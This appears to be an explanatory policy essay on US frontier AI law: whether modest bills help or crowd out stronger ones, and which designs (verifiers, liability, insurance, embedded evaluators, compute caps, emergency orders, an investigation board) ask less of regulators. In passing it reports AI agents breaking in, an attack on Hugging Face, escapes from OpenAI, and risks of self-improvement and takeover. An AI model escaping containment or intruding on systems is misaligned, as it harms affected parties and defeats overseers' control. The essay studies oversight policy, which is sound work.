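When the possible help and harm are the same size, a critic has to believe that harm is more likely in order to oppose a partial measure, and that is hard to believe about a simple reporting rule. A critic who thinks the possible harm is much larger than the possible help needs only a small chance of it. A light law probably couldn't raise the risk by five percentage points directly, but it might do so indirectly by stopping stronger laws from passing.

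### Using up the political will

Congress passes few laws, so the first law on a subject may be the only one for years. Winter and Bullock count 27 bills from 2023 that became law.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong law would cut the risk by five points and has a 30 per cent chance of passing if Congress does nothing now. If passing the weak law first lowers that chance to 20 per cent, that reduces expected safety by half a point, slightly more than the 0.4 points the weak law adds. If passing it raises the chance to 40 per cent instead, the weak law's total benefit is 0.9 points.

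Some evidence suggests that weak measures reduce support for strong ones. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein report six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. People were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that signed households up for green energy by default. The mild measure seems to have given them false hope of a cheap solution. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the mild measure would achieve, though people still supported that measure.

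These were surveys about climate change, not votes in Congress on AI, but they suggest that supporters of a modest AI law should say plainly how limited it is. Saying so would also reduce the danger of false reassurance.

Asking only for partial measures may make a law harder to pass. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, argued in July 2025 that it is bad politics to call AI the biggest and riskiest thing ever and then ask for very little. Politicians who take up a cause usually want a solution they can present as their own. Leicht expected the campaign to lose some of its most active potential supporters this way, though he granted that other politicians would prefer a small request.

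Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI complains in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that Washington is using up political will on preempting state laws when it could be passing safety measures with broader support. A modest federal law without preemption would avoid that fight, but it would lose the support of Republicans who want a federal law mainly to restrain the states.

### Do weak laws get stronger?

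Four American laws that started out weak show how differently this can go:

| Weak law | Later change | Wait | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 law against mislabeled drugs | Companies had to show that new drugs were safe (1938) | 32 years | More than 100 deaths |
| 1955 law funding research on air pollution | Binding national limits (1970) | 15 years | Several laws in between, and public protest |
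| 1965 law requiring a mild warning on cigarette packs | A stronger warning and a ban on radio and television advertising (1970) | 5 years | An expiry date |
| 1976 chemicals law | The EPA no longer had to choose the least burdensome rule (2016) | 40 years | State laws |

Air pollution law is the best example of why starting small can help. A 1955 US law mostly paid for studies, and a 1963 law required the government to publish scientific reviews of each pollutant's effects on people. When Congress demanded national limits at the end of 1970, the new Environmental Protection Agency set them for six pollutants in four months, relying largely on that earlier work. It was therefore useful to gather information and train staff years before anyone had the power to act on what they learned.

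The cigarette law made things worse at first. The Federal Trade Commission had been about to require blunt warnings on packs and in advertisements. Congress instead required a much milder warning on packs and barred regulators from requiring any in advertisements until July 1969. As that date approached, regulators prepared strict new rules, and Congress had to take up the subject again. Without the expiry date, the bar might have lasted much longer.

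The table lists famous laws, and people remember weak laws mainly when they later become important, so it probably overstates how often that happens. Other early laws become irrelevant. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which put copy controls and royalties on digital audio recorders. People were soon copying music on ordinary computers, which the act didn't cover.

#### From SB 53 to the federal bills

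The short record of AI law is partly encouraging. Illinois added audits to the basic duties in California's SB 53, and Knapp says the state explicitly built on California's and New York's efforts to advance a national standard. The June federal draft borrowed wording from SB 53 and added licensed auditors, and the July bill added emergency powers. OpenAI's federal plan says the federal government must build on the three state laws.

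When lawmakers learn something new, they can also propose an amendment to an existing bill, which is much easier than writing a new bill and finding sponsors for it. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

But SB 53 also seems to have weakened New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After California enacted SB 53, Governor Kathy Hochul used that milder law as a model for her amendments, which removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York might have weakened the bill anyway, because the industry was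 lobbying hard against it.

Colorado also replaced its first AI law, which covered uses such as hiring and lending, with one that Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. The first law was at least demanding enough for companies to fight. A weak law may survive more easily because nobody has much reason to attack it, but there may also be little reason to improve it.

So SB 53 probably made later laws more likely, and some of those laws are stronger than it is. The federal proposals would go furthest, but Congress hasn't passed any of them. A weak law does much less harm if other governments can pass stronger ones, which is why Bullock objected so strongly to the June draft's broad preemption.

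### When the risk is high and time is short

Some people think partial measures are a distraction. A reader commenting on one of Leicht's posts wrote that "narrow and modular policies are unlikely to save humanity", and preferred to bet on a crisis that would make much stronger measures politically possible.

Another example with invented numbers shows why this view is reasonable. Suppose the risk is 80 per cent, and a halt to AI development would cut it to 20 per cent. Each percentage point added to the chance of a halt then cuts the risk by 0.6 points. A modest law that directly cuts the risk by 0.4 points does net harm if it makes a halt even one point less likely, and if it makes a halt one point more likely, that indirect benefit is larger than the direct one. People who expect disaster soon should therefore judge a modest law mainly by its effect on later decisions.

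Winter and Bullock tell supporters of stricter rules to back modest ones while they keep campaigning for more. They argue that a treaty banning frontier AI development has no realistic chance in the near future, while transparency laws have already passed.

Leicht argues that campaigning for a halt would make things worse. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new data centers in March 2026. Leicht expects any halt passed by such politicians to apply only in the United States, since a treaty would take far longer than an election campaign allows. Development would then move to countries where American voters have no influence. He also doubts that a radical proposal would help moderate ones, because moderates such as Mark Warner attacked the data center ban instead of offering a gentler version.

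Warner offered a fairly demanding safety bill of his own six months later, so moderates were more open to strong rules than Leicht thought. The hacking incidents probably contributed more to this than the data center ban did. *contra leicht on ai pauses* also objects that Leicht treats a pause as a random draw from a fixed set of possible futures. A pause might improve the odds of a good outcome if researchers used the time well.

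The expectation that a crisis will produce legislation has already been tested once. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which a researcher's resignation over the risk of extinction went viral and companies disclosed more break-ins by their AI agents. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, but Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. A worse crisis might produce a law, as the drug poisonings of 1937 did, but reformers had been pushing a stronger drug bill since 1933, so Congress already had something to work from.

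A halt would also need inspectors who could tell whether a data center was training a forbidden model. Hiring and training them now would help whether or not a halt came. The details of a safety framework would matter much less under a halt, so people who think a halt is urgent have good reason to let others argue about those details.

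## Which kinds of rule ask less of legislators and regulators?

Congress would not need to understand frontier AI very well if it could leave the hard judgments to someone who does. Some rules give those judgments to private auditors, courts, insurers or evaluators inside the companies. Others, such as a limit on how much computing power a company may use to improve its models, require less judgment. The rules that require the least expertise tend to require the most political will, which is also scarce.

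### Regulatory markets

The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), argues that under conventional regulation, legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements quickly. It also argues that if they leave that work to industry, companies end up making choices about risk that voters should control.

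Under their plan, the government decides what result it wants, such as a low rate of fraudulent payments approved by banks' AI systems. It licenses several private regulators that have shown they can deliver the result, and every bank must hire one. The private regulators write the detailed rules, inspect the banks and compete for their business. Competition gives the regulators a reason to invent better tools, such as software that samples a bank's transactions automatically. The government audits the regulators to check that they are delivering the result.

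In the original proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), private regulators compete on price and convenience rather than on how well they achieve the public goal, so the government has to measure the result itself. It can count fraudulent payments, but nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI catastrophe. Officials would no longer need to know how to make a model safe, but they would still need to know whether a private regulator had done it. Hadfield and Clark accept that their approach will not suit every problem.

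### Verification organizations in the 2026 bills

The independent verification organizations in recent bills are a version of this idea. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes these organizations, describes a scheme that companies opt into in return for public trust and "legal clarity". Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, and a company can use their approval as evidence in court.

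There are conflicting accounts of SB 813, a similar California bill. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill, which would have shielded verified companies from lawsuits, failed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists it as enacted in September, but as a licensing scheme that is voluntary for developers.

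The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. The U.S. House text would require license applicants to submit their tests, their methods and a plan for keeping both up to date. The under secretary for AI security could grant a license only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke it if new technology made the methods obsolete. Verifiers could therefore improve their tests without waiting for Congress. But an office with no money of its own would have to judge those tests, with help from expert panels.

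Verifiers would report at least every six months, and within a week of deciding an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the next tier of developers would need only an audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

### When developers choose their auditors

Under most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. Suppose one verifier objects to three releases in ten and another to one in ten. A delay costs far more than either verifier's fee, so the developer hires the second. The first loses business until it relaxes its standards, which gives the second a reason to relax its own further. The FRONTIER Act's top tier has only about five companies, so a verifier that lost one client would lose about a fifth of its market. Under the Illinois law, Bullock expects that only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit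 would deter companies from hiring auditors who approve everything.

The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get the report softened. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These measures would help, but the developer would still choose its verifier.

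Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and that an independent administrator, rather than the developers, assign the verifiers and pay them. The administrator would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and neither the developers nor the original verifier could veto that work.

There is good evidence that assigning auditors works. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment with several hundred factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely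 to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The repeat measurements probably mattered, and an AI regulator can't remeasure catastrophic risk the way an inspector can remeasure smoke.

Assignment is also hard to get through Congress. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign credit-rating agencies to new securities. The final Dodd–Frank Act ordered a study first, and regulators never adopted the system.

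Assigning auditors to developers would not create more auditors either. Kalkar and colleagues note that the few qualified evaluators often belong to the same social circles as the developers' staff and share their views about AI risk. An assigned verifier may also see only what the developer chooses to show. Kalkar and colleagues would let verifiers report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

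### Liability

Courts already apply one such rule, negligence law, under which a company pays for harm that it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Legislators don't have to list the right precautions, because the company, which knows its models best, decides which precautions are worth the money. A judge or jury reviews that decision if someone gets hurt. The meaning of reasonable care can also change with the technology without a new law. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a specific duty of care for AI developers, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

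Liability works well only if the company can afford to pay for the harm and someone survives to sue. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, so a million deaths would count as a loss of about $13 trillion. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing that loss, the expected harm is $130 billion. But a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. The threat of a lawsuit would give it a reason to spend at most $5 billion on removing the risk, when removing it would be worth $130 billion.

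Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a company caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. The company would then pay while it still could. But a jury would have to estimate how close the company had come to a catastrophe, which specialists can't do reliably. And the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm. A break-in that did $1 million of damage might therefore cost the company about $10 million in total, however dangerous it was.

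### Insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous model could lose its own money, whereas the FRONTIER Act protects verifiers from most lawsuits. Developers would pay premiums, and careful ones could expect to pay less. Insurers have done similar work before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, sent inspectors to its customers' boilers because it had to pay when one exploded. Boilers exploded often, so the inspectors could learn what made them fail.

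Insurers have no such record of AI catastrophes, and one faulty model could cause losses in many places at once. Insurers tend to avoid risks like that. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the losses.

Nuclear power suggests how much insurance can cover. An American plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and reactor owners would jointly pay for damage beyond that, up to roughly $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion. An insurer only needs to care about losses it might pay for, so a policy with a $16 billion limit gives it the same incentive to prevent a $20 billion disaster as to prevent human extinction.

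Congress would still have to choose the minimum amount of insurance. A low figure would do little, and one so high that no insurer would sell the policy would amount to a ban. Insurance is much better suited to ordinary cyberattacks than to loss of control. Even Dario Amodei, whose company would face some of the lawsuits, wants regulation in addition to existing liability law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability isn't enough on its own.

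### Laws that change on schedule

Congress can also plan for its own mistakes, most simply by giving a law an expiry date so that members have to look at it again. This works when powerful people want the law to continue. Every five years since 1992, Congress has renewed the fees that drug companies pay for faster reviews, which the companies want. But in July 2023 it let a program for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapse. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate. AI safety duties might lapse too, because the companies that have to obey them would have little reason to lobby for their renewal.

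Scheduled reviews are safer because the old rule stays in force if officials do nothing. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its coverage thresholds at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. This is slow because better algorithms quickly make compute thresholds obsolete.

An agency with the power to change a threshold at any time could move faster. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the Act's compute threshold, and the European Parliament or the member governments can object, normally within three months. Under the FRONTIER Act, thresholds can be raised but not lowered, which is a mistake for compute but makes more sense for company spending. As spending on AI grows, a fixed $10 billion threshold covers more companies, so officials will mostly want to raise it.

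Writing a spending trigger takes little technical knowledge, but someone still has to decide what the companies it covers should do. Under an adaptive law, a taxpayer-funded agency makes those decisions, but the law will still go out of date if the agency is short of staff or afraid of lawsuits.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements:

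1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
5. Companies and governments control the overall pace of progress.

The first two are already in several bills. Embedded evaluators would reduce what officials need to know, because an official who requests documents has to know which ones to ask for. An evaluator who attends the meetings can hear about a problem before anyone writes a report, and can learn about new methods when the staff do.

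Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to accept embedded evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over what the evaluators may publish. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, either company can settle such disputes by ending it.

Embedded inspectors can also miss problems. Dozens of federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its London traders lost about $6 billion. Inspectors who spend years among a company's staff may come to see its risks as the staff do. To prevent this, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most.

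### Limits on pace

Amodei's speed limit is a cooling-off period before a company can use a new model for research on better ones. It would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, faster and faster. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

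Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day waits hopelessly inadequate. If models reach a critical level of capability after six more generations, as Häggström supposes they might, these waits would add at most 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, but only if companies could make no progress with their older models in the meantime.

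Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good choices by companies and governments can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, well-run companies would still build something they couldn't control. Mowshowitz also calls the best practice Anthropic offers "woefully inadequate", and thinks a company that stays in the lead to set a good example also encourages its rivals to race.

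In September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A binding law that Anthropic didn't write would address much of that concern.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo runs, wants to limit how companies use their computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company devotes 64 per cent of its computing power to research that makes its models more capable. They would cap this share at 15 per cent and let the company use the rest to serve customers or study safety.

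Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid AI self-improvement) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place. Congress can't pass a law by January, so companies would have to start voluntarily.

Auditors can measure a share of compute more easily than safety, but they would have to decide which research makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define such research precisely. An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), mostly avoids this problem. Under it, a company might have to use 70 per cent of its compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety work, and publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work. The company would gain little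 by hiding other research in the safety work, because its rivals could read it.

That proposal has four options, which differ in how much skill they demand from the government:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their models. Inspectors could enforce this by checking that all compute went to customers.
- Companies devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and to published safety work.
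- Companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Companies keep their risk below a legal maximum, which outside assessors estimate.

Lifland and colleagues think the last option would be ideal if a government ran it well, but also the easiest for an incompetent or malicious government to ruin. It could also be looser than it sounds, because their example limit of 1 per cent existential risk per month would allow about 11 per cent over a year.

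The first option needs almost no technical judgment, and they believe the government could impose it today. But it would stop some of the world's most valuable companies from improving their main product, and Congress has so far failed to pass even a requirement to report accidents.

### Emergency orders

If Congress gives an official the power to stop a model, it doesn't have to predict exactly how the model will become dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would need only a preliminary judgment for the first 45 days of a suspension. The final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and each renewal would require a new finding.

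The order could also cover only certain uses or users, so the secretary could stop a model's use for hacking while letting hospitals keep using it. The order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the company met them.

A company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the first order lapsed. The secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, but would also choose who ran the hearing. Taxpayers would fund the work, and the company would bear the lost sales even if the order was a mistake.

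The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition would cover a risk that exists today even if the disaster were years away. A worried secretary could use this wording to act early, and a hostile one could use it against almost any frontier model. The outcome would depend on one official's judgment, when there might be only days to learn about the model.

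### An investigation board

Investigators need less foresight because they study things that have already gone wrong. Congress could create a permanent board to investigate AI incidents, as it did for plane crashes, with its own budget and the power to demand documents and witnesses. The FRONTIER Act does not create such a board.

After the attack on Hugging Face, a board could have obtained OpenAI's logs and asked about earlier escapes. It would have needed only a few dozen people who could read the logs and knew what to ask, not a theory of safe AI. Employees might speak more openly to investigators who couldn't punish anyone. Congress could pay for the board with taxes or a fee on developers, and could require the Commerce Department to answer each recommendation in public.

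The department could still reject the recommendations, and the board would be useless after an irreversible disaster. But the escapes at OpenAI alone would give the board plenty to study before then.

### Who would have to be competent instead

The table compares these designs on the five parts of competence. "Moves" means that someone other than Congress or the regulator has to meet the demand.

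| Design | Will to act | Knowledge | Keeping pace | Execution | Correcting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Remains | Moves to verifiers, but officials must judge them | Moves to verifiers | Partly moves to verifiers | Remains, through licensing |
| Liability | Mostly removed, since the law exists | Moves to companies and courts | Moves to courts | Moves to victims and courts | Moves to courts, after the harm |
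| Compulsory insurance | Remains | Moves to insurers, except for the minimum cover | Moves to insurers | Mostly moves to insurers | Moves to insurers |
| Adaptive statutes | Remains, and returns at each expiry date | Moves from Congress to an agency | Moves from Congress to an agency | Remains | Moves from Congress to an agency |
| Embedded evaluators | Remains, unless companies volunteer | Moves to evaluators | Moves to evaluators | Partly moves to evaluators | Remains |
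| Limits on compute use | Grows | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Moves to auditors | Remains |
| Emergency orders | Moves to the commerce secretary | Moves to the commerce secretary | Mostly removed | Remains | Partly removed, since orders expire |
| Investigation board | Remains | Moves to investigators | Mostly removed | Moves to the board | Remains, with better evidence |
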